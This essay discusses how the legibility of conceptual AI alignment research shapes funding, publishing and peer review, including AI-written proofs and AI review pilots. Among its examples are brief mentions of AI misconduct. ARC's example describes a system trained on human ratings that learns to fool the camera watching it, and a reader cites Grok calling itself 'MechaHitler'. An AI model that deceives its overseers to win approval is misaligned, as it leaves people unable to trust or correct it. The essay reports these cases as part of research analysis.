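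Feld and colleagues had to email 167 economists to recruit 30. At that rate, recruiting 47 judges would mean inviting about 260 people, far more than work on a typical conceptual agenda, so many of the judges would have to come from mathematics, philosophy or machine learning. This might be an advantage, since outside specialists are among the people distillation should help.

A third version of each argument, with better prose but no new examples or newly stated assumptions, would separate the effect of polish from the effect of distillation. It would also raise the number of judges needed to about 70. The same design could test fluent explanations written by AI.

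The results would apply best to short arguments and fairly quick decisions, because few volunteers would spend as long on each of eight arguments as Harwood and Gillen spent on the resampling theorem. The judges' ratings of importance would be even harder to score, because researchers can't build a known amount of importance into an argument. They could test whether distillation brought those ratings closer together, but the judges might agree and all be wrong.

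## Does the demand for legibility change what gets researched?

Readers can misjudge a finished piece of work because of how clearly its author explains it. The demand for clear explanation may also affect which work people start. Suppose a researcher has one idea that can be explained on a page, so that any funder can see what the money would buy, and another that is only a suspicion that the usual definition of a goal is wrong. The researcher can't yet put the suspicion into words and might need two years to work it out. If funders and colleagues reward only what they can follow, the researcher has good reason to choose the first idea even if the second matters more. If everyone chose this way, the field could publish only clear, correct work and still neglect its hardest problems.

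### Forests, surnames and strangers

The political scientist James Scott made an argument of this kind about governments in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Early states knew very little about their subjects' land, wealth or even identity. Officials replaced complicated local customs with permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and land registers so that they could record and monitor society from the centre. Scott called this making society *legible*.

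Scott's beekeeping comparison shows why people want legibility. In a traditional straw hive, the arrangement of honey and young bees varied from hive to hive, so collecting the honey often meant destroying the colony. A modern hive keeps the two apart and has removable frames, so the beekeeper can inspect the colony and take the honey without killing the bees.

Local customs often work well for the people who use them. In Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott notes that local names identify people and places precisely for those who live there, whereas official names guide a "stranger". Similarly, members of a research group may understand each other's private vocabulary perfectly, and a distillation mostly helps everyone else.

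Scott's main example of the damage is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters replaced mixed woodland with uniform rows of trees that were easy to count and cut. According to the essay *Seeing Like a State Means Missing What Matters*, the first generation of trees did very well, but the second produced 20–30% less timber because the foresters had destroyed the fungi, insects and other life the trees depended on. A research field could decline with a similar delay. For some years, people could write clear papers about ideas from an earlier, messier period, and nobody would notice that they had stopped producing new ones.

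Scott didn't think legibility alone leads to disaster, though. In a passage that *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) reproduces, he writes that legibility only provides the capacity for large-scale social engineering. Disaster also requires planners whose ideology makes them want to use that capacity, an authoritarian state determined to use it, and a society too weak to resist. No alignment funder has that sort of power, and a researcher whom one funder rejects can apply to another. But conceptual work depends on only a few funders, and if they all prefer clear proposals, someone with an unclear one may have no other funder to apply to.

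### Answering to people who can't follow

In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher Nguyen argues that requiring experts to justify themselves to outsiders will distort what they say or what they do. Nguyen's reason is that many of an expert's real reasons make sense only to people with the same training, so experts will look for reasons that outsiders can grasp.

The mildest distortion is that experts act as before but invent a reason. A doctor may follow a trained instinct and then write down something that fits the official criteria. The philosopher Onora O'Neill had already described this deception, but Nguyen thinks the distortion can go much further. When the US National Endowment for the Arts came under political attack, members of Congress complained that the plays it funded had sold few tickets. An arts funder in that position could rule out plays that would sell badly and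 choose the best of the rest on artistic grounds. Or it could choose plays for their ticket sales, in which case its experts would no longer be using their expertise.

Nguyen cites research on American law schools as evidence that people do change their goals in this way. Administrators at first weighed a magazine's rankings against other things they valued. Within a decade, most seemed to have made the rankings their main goal.

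Conceptual alignment researchers have experienced at least the mild version. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) apologized because every paper he had written for academic publication did "a pretty bad job" of saying what had confused him before and how the result helped. He knew of no AI venue where an author could simply report being a little less confused about something. This may partly explain why Open Philanthropy's reviewers had trouble seeing why MIRI's results mattered. The papers presented theorems, but the researchers cared mostly about the confusion the theorems had cleared up.

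There is less evidence that researchers choose different questions because they have to explain themselves. Most of Nguyen's cases involve numbers that people can easily turn into targets, such as ticket sales, rankings and graduation rates. An explanation doesn't give researchers a score to aim for, and a good one might persuade readers to support a strange question they would otherwise have ignored. Nguyen also distinguishes between publishing information so that others can use it and publishing it so that others can assess the author. Distillers usually want others to use the information, but a funder could still use a distillation for assessment, and researchers who expect this may start to choose topics that distil well.

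### Is a fellow researcher an outsider?

Nguyen is mainly concerned with experts who answer to the general public, and thinks the harm is much smaller when they answer to other experts. The harm doesn't disappear, because even two groups of chemists have different specialities, instruments and histories. In conceptual alignment work, the gap between colleagues can be very wide. If Kosoy was right that only three people fully understood the original infra-Bayesianism posts, almost every other alignment researcher was an outsider to that work.

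Lack of time can have the same effect as lack of training. Nguyen describes a scientist who becomes a chief executive and still knows enough to judge the company's research, but no longer has the time, so relies on something simpler. The economists who spent four and a half minutes on each paper in Feld and colleagues' experiment were in much the same position. So a researcher who writes for busy colleagues may feel nearly as much pressure to simplify as one who writes for the public.

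The case for trusting experts without an explanation is also weaker in conceptual alignment research than in Nguyen's examples. An experienced paediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby needs urgent attention and may not be able to say how, but paediatricians find out what happens to the babies. Conceptual alignment researchers mostly don't find out whether their hunches were right, so it is harder for them to train their intuitions and for others to know which ones to trust.

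Nguyen's best hope for judging remote specialists is a chain of trust, an idea from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Most people can't judge a theoretical physicist, but they can see that bridges stay up, so they can trust engineers, who trust materials scientists, who trust applied physicists, who trust the theorists. Conceptual alignment work has some of these links, because mathematicians can vouch for a proof and decision theorists for a definition. Neighbouring experts can therefore tell a funder that the mathematics is sound, but the funder has no equivalent of the bridge to look at, because nobody has yet used the work to build a safe superintelligent machine.

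### MIRI stops explaining

In November 2018, MIRI largely stopped trying to explain its work to outsiders. It announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organization unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

One of Soares's reasons was that MIRI was in a hurry, and he thought its researchers would make faster progress if they concentrated on new work rather than exposition and felt no pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience. He also doubted that outsiders were gaining much, because he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood the motives for the research.

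Soares compared this work to that of Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic effects but could convey his intuitions only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later read Faraday's work and put it into a few equations. Soares thought most scientists could reasonably skip the notes and wait for the equations.

Another reason was safety. Soares gave two examples of what a successful theory of alignment might resemble. One was interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so the square root of 2 might be given as "between 1.414 and 1.415". This makes errors visible but doesn't make anything faster, so MIRI could safely publish a theory like it. The other was probability theory, which can't recognize a cat in a picture by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Publishing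 a theory like that could help people build dangerous AI sooner, and researchers can't easily tell in advance which kind they have.

Researchers at MIRI, including Soares, reported that this worry made them shy away from new ideas. They said they could think more freely at closed retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything. Soares added that people underestimate how much attention they spend on how their work will look to others. These are the researchers' own impressions, but they are among the few first-hand reports that an audience can affect what alignment researchers let themselves think about.

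Parts of Soares's account weaken the case against exposition. He wrote that the researchers became less confused by writing the logical induction paper, so the time they spent on it wasn't simply lost to research. And Maxwell could distil Faraday's work only because he could read it. Under MIRI's policy, a future Maxwell would have to work at MIRI or get special permission to read its research. Soares also mentions Archimedes, who used intuition to solve calculus problems nearly two thousand years before mathematicians had a version they could teach. His example shows that intuition can get far ahead of formal theory, and that other people may then have to wait a long time for a version they can learn.

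Soares admitted that the policy had substantial drawbacks. It would make it harder for MIRI to recruit people, collaborate with researchers elsewhere and get useful criticism, and harder for prospective donors to know whether its work deserved support. The following May, MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported that "our research continued apace". This may well have been true, but outsiders had almost no way to check it. Nobody outside MIRI could refute a private result the way Harwood and Gillen refuted the resampling theorem, which Wentworth and Lorell had published.

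MIRI still raised money under the policy, including two further grants from Open Philanthropy, in 2019 and 2020, worth more than $10 million together. But MIRI had already published logical induction and had spent years talking to the funder's advisers. A newcomer without a public record could hardly have raised much by promising results that nobody would see. So a field that accepts private work probably favours people who are already well known.

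Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018) that MIRI's experiment in keeping research private would at least generate data about what happens when an organization does this. By 2024, readers of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* were welcoming a turn towards policy and outreach. The experiment generated less data than it might have, because a change of strategy is some evidence of how an organization rates its earlier plans but doesn't let other researchers examine the private ideas, find out where they failed and perhaps repair them.

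### Problems that leaders can't see

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has worried about a different effect of legibility. In November 2025, Wei Dai, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argued that work on well-understood safety problems could do harm. His argument has four steps:

1. Company leaders and governments are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow others to, while they can see that it has serious unsolved safety problems.
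2. When researchers solve one of these visible problems, they remove a reason to wait, so deployment comes sooner.
3. Problems that leaders can't see or understand don't delay deployment, and researchers now have less time to solve them.
4. Work on highly visible problems may therefore have little or even negative value, and the most valuable work is making hidden problems visible.

He ranks this above solving hidden problems directly. A problem is hard to solve while it is obscure, and a company is unlikely to use a solution to a problem it doesn't know it has.

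A hypothetical example illustrates how much depends on the first step. Suppose that at the current pace researchers need 10 years to solve a visible problem and 15 to solve a hidden one. They could add people to the visible problem and solve it in 6 years, or they could explain the hidden problem to leaders within 6 years without solving either problem sooner. In the middle column, leaders wait until they see no unsolved problems. In the last column, they deploy in year 8 whatever happens.

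| What researchers do | If leaders wait | If leaders deploy in year 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | Deployment in year 10, hidden problem unsolved | Both problems unsolved |
| Solve the visible problem sooner | Deployment in year 6, hidden problem unsolved | Only the hidden problem unsolved |
| Make the hidden problem visible | Deployment in year 15, both problems solved | Both problems unsolved |

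If leaders wait, extra work on the visible problem loses four years, while explaining the hidden one prevents the disaster. If they don't wait, only the extra work helps.

### Would leaders wait?

Many readers doubted that they would. One pointed out that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Others expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if somebody clearly showed that it had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe.

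Wei Dai replied that his conclusion would still hold for whichever problems do delay deployment. He thought that for most AI companies these include a model helping terrorists build biological weapons or openly wishing for human extinction. With this restriction the argument remains valid, but its claim is much narrower, because solving a problem doesn't bring a release forward if the company wouldn't have delayed the release over it.

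Wei Dai thought of the argument while wondering why he felt bad that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. One commenter used the same example to argue against him. The commenter argued that if Carlsmith helped write the specification of how Anthropic's models should behave, the specification would be better, and that Anthropic would never have delayed a model because its specification was mediocre. The commenter concluded that without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon and with worse instructions.

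The same commenter thought that the best time to work on a danger is often when it is most visible, because researchers can then run experiments on it. Wei Dai himself mentioned a related argument by Christiano, that researchers may have to learn to align current models before they can solve the more obscure problem of aligning much more capable ones. He responded by asking whether there are even more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

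Wentworth accepted a similar conclusion for a different reason. He worried less about lost time than about researchers solving a visible problem in a way that makes a hidden one worse. His main example was training models on people's ratings of their answers. ARC's story of the diamond in the vault suggests how this could happen, because a system trained to satisfy whoever is watching the camera may learn to fool the camera. But Wentworth was also suspicious of any argument that people should avoid an obvious improvement because others will react badly to it. Wei Dai thought the usual argument against making AI more capable has the same form.

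Another reader thought the two sides mostly disagree about which problems are hidden, and from whom. Researchers who run experiments on current models may also believe they are working on dangers executives don't yet understand. Both sides could then accept Wei Dai's reasoning and continue their current work.

### An argument without examples

Wei Dai's post originally contained no examples of hidden problems, and several readers complained. He had left examples out deliberately because he expected readers to dismiss a problem that seemed real to him but obscure to most people, instead of recognizing it as an example.

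That may be true, but anyone with a bad idea could give the same excuse. One commenter suggested that visible problems might tend to be the important ones, in which case the post would divert scarce researchers into "fruitless navel-gazing". Another asked how to tell whether people working on obscure problems were making something worthwhile understandable or wasting their time. Wei Dai's argument gives people a reason to look for hidden problems, but it doesn't help them recognize a real one.

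On 9 November he published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of topics he had spent years trying to explain. Some are about human nature, such as the possibility that much of human morality comes from competition for status, or that power over vast future colonies would corrupt people's values. Others are about strategy, such as his suspicion that a short pause in AI development is worth surprisingly little compared with a long one, because AI could go wrong in many separate ways.

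For example, suppose four separate problems each have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if left unsolved.

| Problems solved during the pause | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% |
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 100% |

A pause long enough to solve one problem adds about 6 percentage points, but the time spent on the last problem adds 50. A reader can now make a specific objection, for instance that one good idea might solve several problems at once, or that researchers would solve the easy ones first and then get stuck. This claim was fairly easy to make explicit, but the one about status and morality would be much harder.

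Wei Dai wrote that some of the problems he had raised have become better understood over time, but he struggled not to feel "some hopelessness" about explaining all of them to everyone who matters. He suggested that it might be more effective to convince leaders that important problems they can't see probably exist, so that they don't make huge decisions based only on the visible ones. This advice is sensible, but a leader can't do much with it because it doesn't identify anything to check and would apply just as well after researchers had solved every real problem.

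A record of past surprises would make the warning more convincing. One commenter asked for an example of a problem that once seemed obscure and is now obviously important. The problem of an AI's off switch is a reasonable candidate, because Armstrong's scheme failed but got people to take the problem seriously. Wei Dai values this kind of progress most. Soares remembers a broader change since 1998, when serious people answered worries about AI by saying somebody could just unplug it. He thinks machine-learning researchers began to take the worries seriously only after the people who held them had become much less confused.

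Wei Dai's argument therefore supports distillation, but mainly of problems. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" distilled one problem, and outsiders could then work on it. A funder who pays only for work that is already easy to follow would do the opposite of what Wei Dai recommends, because somebody has to work on a hidden problem for a while before anyone can explain it.

### Explaining later

The argument that demanding legibility distorts research is most convincing if researchers have to explain an idea before they may work on it. But they could explain it later. Wentworth wanted to wait until he had found the right formal version of his theory, and Soares expected MIRI's understanding to be distilled eventually. Waiting protects immature ideas, as long as readers know which ideas are immature and somebody does explain them in the end.

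The person who explains an idea also doesn't have to be the person who had it. A researcher who works with an adjunct distiller can follow a hunch without constantly imagining how it will look to a funder, because the distiller can worry about that. Faraday and Maxwell divided the work this way, although they didn't plan it. But the arrangement requires notes that somebody else can read and a funder who will pay for the research before the explanation exists.

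Leaving work unexplained distorts research too. Scott's critics have made a similar point about governments. In *Perhaps Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010), a reply to Scott, the economist Brad DeLong describes the tenants of Flavius Apion, a great landowner under the Roman emperor Justinian. The emperor couldn't see clearly what happened in the countryside, but the tenants still weren't free, because Apion, who also ran the emperor's bureaucracy, had armed men who beat those who displeased him. Similarly, if nobody can judge alignment work itself, people with established names and connections decide what counts as good.

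Nguyen accepts this, and gives philosophy as an example. Philosophers used to hire colleagues largely by an intuitive sense of who was "good at philosophy", which helped keep the profession white and male. It took simple statistics to expose the problem. Nguyen advises giving experts a lot of freedom and inspecting their work occasionally instead of constantly.

Open Philanthropy's first large grant to MIRI came fairly close to this. It covered one year, with a strong chance of renewal for the next. Open Philanthropy didn't dictate the research questions, and it planned to wait two years before reassessing the work in depth and looking for a case that was easier to evaluate. MIRI had written up logical induction well before that reassessment was due. A demand for clear results every few months might discourage work like this, and no demand at all might leave it unpublished.

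A funder could also ask applicants to describe what confuses them and why it would matter to be less confused, instead of the result they expect. Soares thought his academic papers had left this out. Many people with half-formed ideas could do this in a page or two, but some couldn't. Soares wrote that he was still too confused to name part of the alignment problem precisely, and someone in that position would need a funder willing to take a risk on the person.

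## What changes when AI systems write the explanations and the reviews?

Most researchers with a half-formed idea will never have a distiller to explain it for them. An AI system can now do much of that work very cheaply, which should reduce research debt. But it can write just as clearly about an idea that is wrong, or that the person submitting the paper doesn't understand. Clear prose is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that an idea is right or that its author understands it, and readers have much more of it to read.

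Before the current AI systems were available, Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, called for "cognitive compilers", tools that translate technical research into forms more people can follow. Oderinwale took the journal Distill as a model, but each Distill article had needed a subject specialist, a visualization expert and a web developer. Oderinwale wanted authors to share reusable parts, so that a paper using a common statistical method could embed an existing interactive explanation of it. A language model can now write much of the code and text on request.

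With AI help, writing a clear draft could save time overall even if few people read it. In the earlier example, a clear draft took its author 60 hours instead of 10 and saved each reader five hours, so it needed 10 readers to make up the extra time. If AI help cut the 60 hours to 15, one reader would be enough. But if each reader then spent five hours checking that the AI had got the idea right, there would be no saving.

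AI can make clear writing weaker evidence that an author understands the idea. Suppose that half of all authors understand their own ideas, and that without AI, 80% of those authors write clearly but only 20% of the rest do. A reader of a clear paper can then be 80% sure that its author understands the idea. If AI lets 95% of both groups write clearly, the reader can be only 50% sure, the same as before reading the paper.

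### Easy to read and hard to learn from

Mathematicians have had to deal with AI-written proofs early. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes proofs with nearly flawless spelling and grammar that explain trivial steps at length and new ones too briefly. They often omit how the result relates to earlier work, or the overview that would help a reader decide whether to continue.

Tao expects AI systems to get better at this, but thinks a proof can also be too polished. When people write up a proof, they leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these show readers where to slow down. An AI system may remove these traces when it fixes the typos. As a young man, Tao learned how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by struggling angrily through his papers, though many other readers would have given up.

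In conceptual alignment work, the step that needs the most care is often an assumption the author finds natural, such as Wentworth's assumption that little information survives over a distance. A smooth rewrite could make that assumption look as safe as the theorem before it. A distiller, human or AI, can prevent this by labelling each step as a theorem, a conjecture or an intuition, but someone has to know which label is correct.

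Tao divides work on a problem into five stages: finding a solution, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory. AI speeds up the first two most, so results pile up unexplained. By August 2026, a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős had dozens of AI-generated proofs. In many cases no expert had offered to vouch for the proof, and some submitters said they weren't qualified to.

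Lorell's computer-checked proof about natural latents has also been verified but not explained. Tao would call it incomplete, because he thinks a proof isn't finished until someone can explain it, even if a computer has verified it. His rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. That seems too strict for a small field. Others were able to improve Lorell's theorem because he published the proof without waiting for an explanation. He also said plainly that the proof was unreadable, and most readers didn't need to know more than that.

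### A talk from every author

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted something like Tao's rule for 2027. Its 99-member committee says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding those problems or why anyone cares about them. The committee worried about a flood of submissions, a fall in their quality, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own papers.

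Submissions to two other theory conferences had already risen by 50% and 66% in a year, and those to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had tripled from 20,000 to 60,000. STOC had received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules.

The new rules limit each author to five submissions and end anonymity, partly so that authors have to stand behind their work. The organizers post every submission publicly. Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose how. Each paper also needs a video of an author explaining it.

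STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20 to 30 minute video covering the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. Authors may make the slides with AI, but a human author must appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering the paper's technical merits.

The limit of five submissions per person did not keep the total down. STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, or nearly 17 for each committee member even if only one member read each paper. The limit does not stop a large number of newcomers from submitting one paper each.

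The video is a better idea, but a recorded talk doesn't show whether the author can answer questions, which was the committee's main worry. Someone could rehearse a script that an AI wrote. A short live conversation would be harder to fake, especially if the reviewer asked for an example that isn't in the paper. Soares's example of two traders and an alien would have made a good question for anyone who said they understood why markets aren't agents. A conference with 1,665 submissions could hardly arrange these conversations, but a journal with four papers under review could. The committee will send out its decisions on 1 February 2027, so nobody knows yet whether the videos help.

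The rules may have the welcome side effect of giving committees more reason to ask what a paper's message is. In 2009 Goldreich complained that committees like this one preferred technical difficulty to an important message. If AI can supply the technique, difficulty is no longer much evidence of an author's ability.

### What is a solution for?

In September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners made a broader complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. A solution used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which mathematicians would then discuss and simplify for years until students could learn them from a textbook. Companies now often rush to announce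 solutions without isolating the new ideas or properly citing the work they rely on.

More than 7,000 people signed the Fields medallists' letter within a week. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), by Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but disagrees that understanding is everyone's main goal. Some mathematicians seek understanding mainly as a way to solve problems, while for others it is the reason to solve them. Gowers thinks the field has benefited from having both.

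Gowers agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve, and gives an example from his childhood. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The differences between successive cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125) are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time. He found that repeatedly taking differences of *n*th powers always leads to a constant, *n*!, the product of the whole numbers up to *n*. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but when teachers later covered the subject, he understood it much better than he would have otherwise. A child who asked an AI system for the pattern would have got the answer without spending hours playing with it.

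In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts. They accept computer-assisted proofs, for instance, and a classification of certain symmetries that runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He says it may take a "village" of mathematicians to interpret what an AI produces, and he doesn't think that is necessarily bad.

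Alignment researchers have a more practical reason than mathematicians to want to understand a proof. They need to know whether the theorem's assumptions hold for a real AI system, and a verified proof that nobody can explain doesn't help them find out. The community working to understand the proof would also have to be small, since some agendas have fewer than ten people.

### A review for under a dollar

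If AI systems produce more papers than people can read, they might also help read them. The largest test so far took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference that received over 30,000 submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review got one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The AI reviews did not include scores or recommendations.

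The system examined each paper in five stages, covering the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then wrote a review, criticized the draft and revised it. The whole run took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper.

Authors and committee members then filled in 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews, rating their agreement with each statement from −2 to 2. They rated the AI reviews higher on six of the nine measures. The table gives the differences that Biswas and colleagues highlight.

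| Measure | AI reviews compared with human ones |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | Better by 0.67 |
| Raising points nobody had considered | Better by 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | Better by 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | Better by 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | Better by 0.48 |
| Overemphasizing minor issues | Worse by 0.38 |
| Making technical errors | Worse by 0.22 |
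| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Worse by 0.11 |

These are the opinions of people who chose to answer, and readers tend to judge fluent text generously. Authors also preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. But the respondents read critically enough to notice that the AI made more mistakes of its own.

Of the committee members who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed things a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it hadn't. So the AI often found real problems that didn't change the verdict, perhaps because they were minor or perhaps because the reviewers had already made up their minds.

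People could also comment on the pilot in their own words. According to a summary by the Alignment Journal, the most common complaint was weak judgement of the big picture, including a paper's novelty and significance, which made up 9.1% of the points raised. Nitpicking came next, at 8.5%. The most common praise, at 5.3%, was for suggestions that authors could act on.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the review system on known errors. They had a language model plant errors in 120 papers accepted at the previous year's conference, making 783 altered versions, and checked whether the system pointed out each error. The share of planted errors it found was 21 percentage points higher than the share found by a model given a single request to review the paper. This is much better evidence of accuracy than the survey, although it compares the system with a simpler AI and not with human reviewers.

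Checks like these would suit some conceptual work well. For example, a review system that can run code could plausibly search for counterexamples to every theorem that states a definite number, as Harwood and Gillen did with the resampling theorem.

But the reviewers of MIRI's papers in 2016 mostly disagreed about whether the work mattered. They could have had a perfect list of technical errors and still not known whether to care about assigning probabilities to the digits of pi. In an ordinary machine-learning paper, a better score on a familiar benchmark gives a reviewer at least a rough idea of why the result matters. Conceptual papers seldom have such a score, so reviewers need the most help judging their importance, and the AI reviews were weakest at that.

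### Making reviewers less vague

An AI system can also comment on a human's review instead of writing its own. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested this in a randomized experiment at ICLR 2025. They selected about half of the conference's nearly 45,000 reviews to be eligible for private AI suggestions, which were sent to the reviewer an hour after submission. The suggestions addressed vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks, and reviewers were free to ignore them.

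Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback. In the control group, reviewers revised 9.4% without prompting, so the feedback seems to have persuaded about one reviewer in six to revise. The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. Researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time, according to the Alignment Journal. Reviewers chose whether to revise, so those who did may have been more conscientious.

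MIRI's late-feedback paper had already answered one of the complaints made about it. An AI system that checks reviews for such complaints could have pointed to the relevant section before the review went out. It could also have asked a reviewer who called the work unimpressive what an impressive result would have looked like.

Thakkar and colleagues designed the system to improve points the reviewer had already made, not to add new ones. If a reviewer never thought about a paper's importance, the system would not suggest doing so. It also ran on a 2024 model, so a current model would probably give better suggestions.

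The Unjournal, an organization that collects evaluations of research, compared overall ratings from humans and AI models on between 33 and 45 papers. Ratings from the strongest models it tried, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro, agreed with the human ratings about as well as the human ratings agreed with each other. The results are preliminary and the margins of error are wide.

Even with more papers, matching the level of agreement between reviewers would be a low standard, because experts in this field disagree so much. A model could agree with each of MIRI's outside reviewers as well as they agreed with each other and still be poor at judging how hard the late-feedback results were to derive.

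### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Conceptual questions have no answer key, so it is difficult to test a model's judgement of them. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by testing how well models judge arguments instead of conclusions. Philosophers can often agree that a particular objection to utilitarianism is relevant, or that the objection fails, even though they may never agree on whether utilitarianism is true.

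In one of their examples, someone claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that she believes is true.
3. So he morally ought to marry her.

The first premise only reports what Dahlia believes, so even someone who thinks nobody has any moral duties could accept it. One critic is therefore wrong to object that it already contains an "ought". A better critic objects to the second premise, that all of Dahlia's beliefs are true, because it implies that whenever she believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it, and that is a moral claim.

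Three experts rated the first objection's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, and all rated the second at 1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the first objection 0.9 for strength and the maximum score for correctness. Its response picked out the word "ought" in the premise and accepted the objection with little further reasoning. Prompts with worked examples led models to reason more carefully and prevented some mistakes of this kind.

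The dataset has since grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts, on subjects including decision theory and AI risk. It now makes up 60% of the index described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), by the same group at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. According to Epoch AI, a model's score on this part is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The experts don't fully agree with one another, so even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

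Another 20% of the index measures consistency. For instance, a model is inconsistent if it gives a 30% chance that companies will build a dangerous AI and a 40% chance that they will build one and lose control of it. This test can be scored without knowing the right answers, although a model can be consistent and wrong. The last 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, many of them about agents that face accurate predictions of their behaviour or deal with copies of themselves. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of these right.

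The highest possible score on the whole index is therefore about

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and the group loosely expected models to start approaching the limit on the rated arguments in about a year.

Models can already tell good objections from bad ones fairly well, at least by these experts' standards. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a high score largely reflects agreement with her. Other raters agreed with her much more than models did, which is reassuring, but they were mostly her colleagues. Cooper and colleagues also warned about an earlier version of the dataset, in which the long critiques they had written were almost always strong and the AI-written ones were more often weak. A model could do well on that version by recognizing the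 writing style.

The ratings also don't cover the kind of importance that matters to a funder. The experts rated how central an objection was to the position it attacked, but they didn't rate whether the position was worth pursuing. A model with a perfect score might rate Thornley's objection to Wentworth and Lorell as strong, but that wouldn't show whether incomplete preferences are a promising way to build an AI that people can shut down.

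*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested models on something close to ARC's game of builder and breaker. One copy of a model proposed counterexamples to a definition, another repaired the definition, and they repeated this thousands of times across 20 concepts. Suppose the definition of lying is saying something false. An honest mistake is a counterexample, so the repaired definition requires that the speaker believe the statement is false. An actor on stage is a counterexample to the repaired definition.

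Human experts rejected many of the models' counterexamples. A model acting as judge also rejected some, but it accepted about twice as many as the humans did. With more rounds, the definitions got longer but no more accurate, as one would expect if the builder kept adding clauses to answer invalid objections. These results suggest that ARC couldn't yet have relied on a model to judge the counterexamples in its contest.

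### The Alignment Journal's plan

Before opening the Alignment Journal to submissions, its organizers wrote in a post about its development that they expected authors and reviewers to use AI heavily. If this causes problems, they would rather change incentives than restrict the tools. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, has been more cautious. For 2026 it let people choose between a ban on language models and a rule that allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to form judgements. About 40% of the reviewers it surveyed strongly preferred the ban, and about 30% strongly preferred the looser rule.

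The journal would first use AI to check papers before they go to reviewers. The system would look for mistakes that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two, such as a mathematical error or a failure to mention a standard counterargument. If it proved accurate enough, the journal might automatically return flagged papers to their authors, who could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any real problems. This would catch many errors with little effort, but it might miss one like the flaw in the resampling proof, where each step looked fine on its own.

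Editors may also get a warning when a paper reads as if an AI wrote most of it. They wouldn't reject it for that reason, but for now papers that read this way tend to be poor. The organizers expect the correlation to reverse once AI writes better than people. One of them, Jess Riedel, doesn't expect bad AI-written papers to overwhelm the journal at first, and thinks editors can reject them by hand. He points to *Quantum*, a volunteer-run physics journal that readily waives its fees and still hadn't been swamped.

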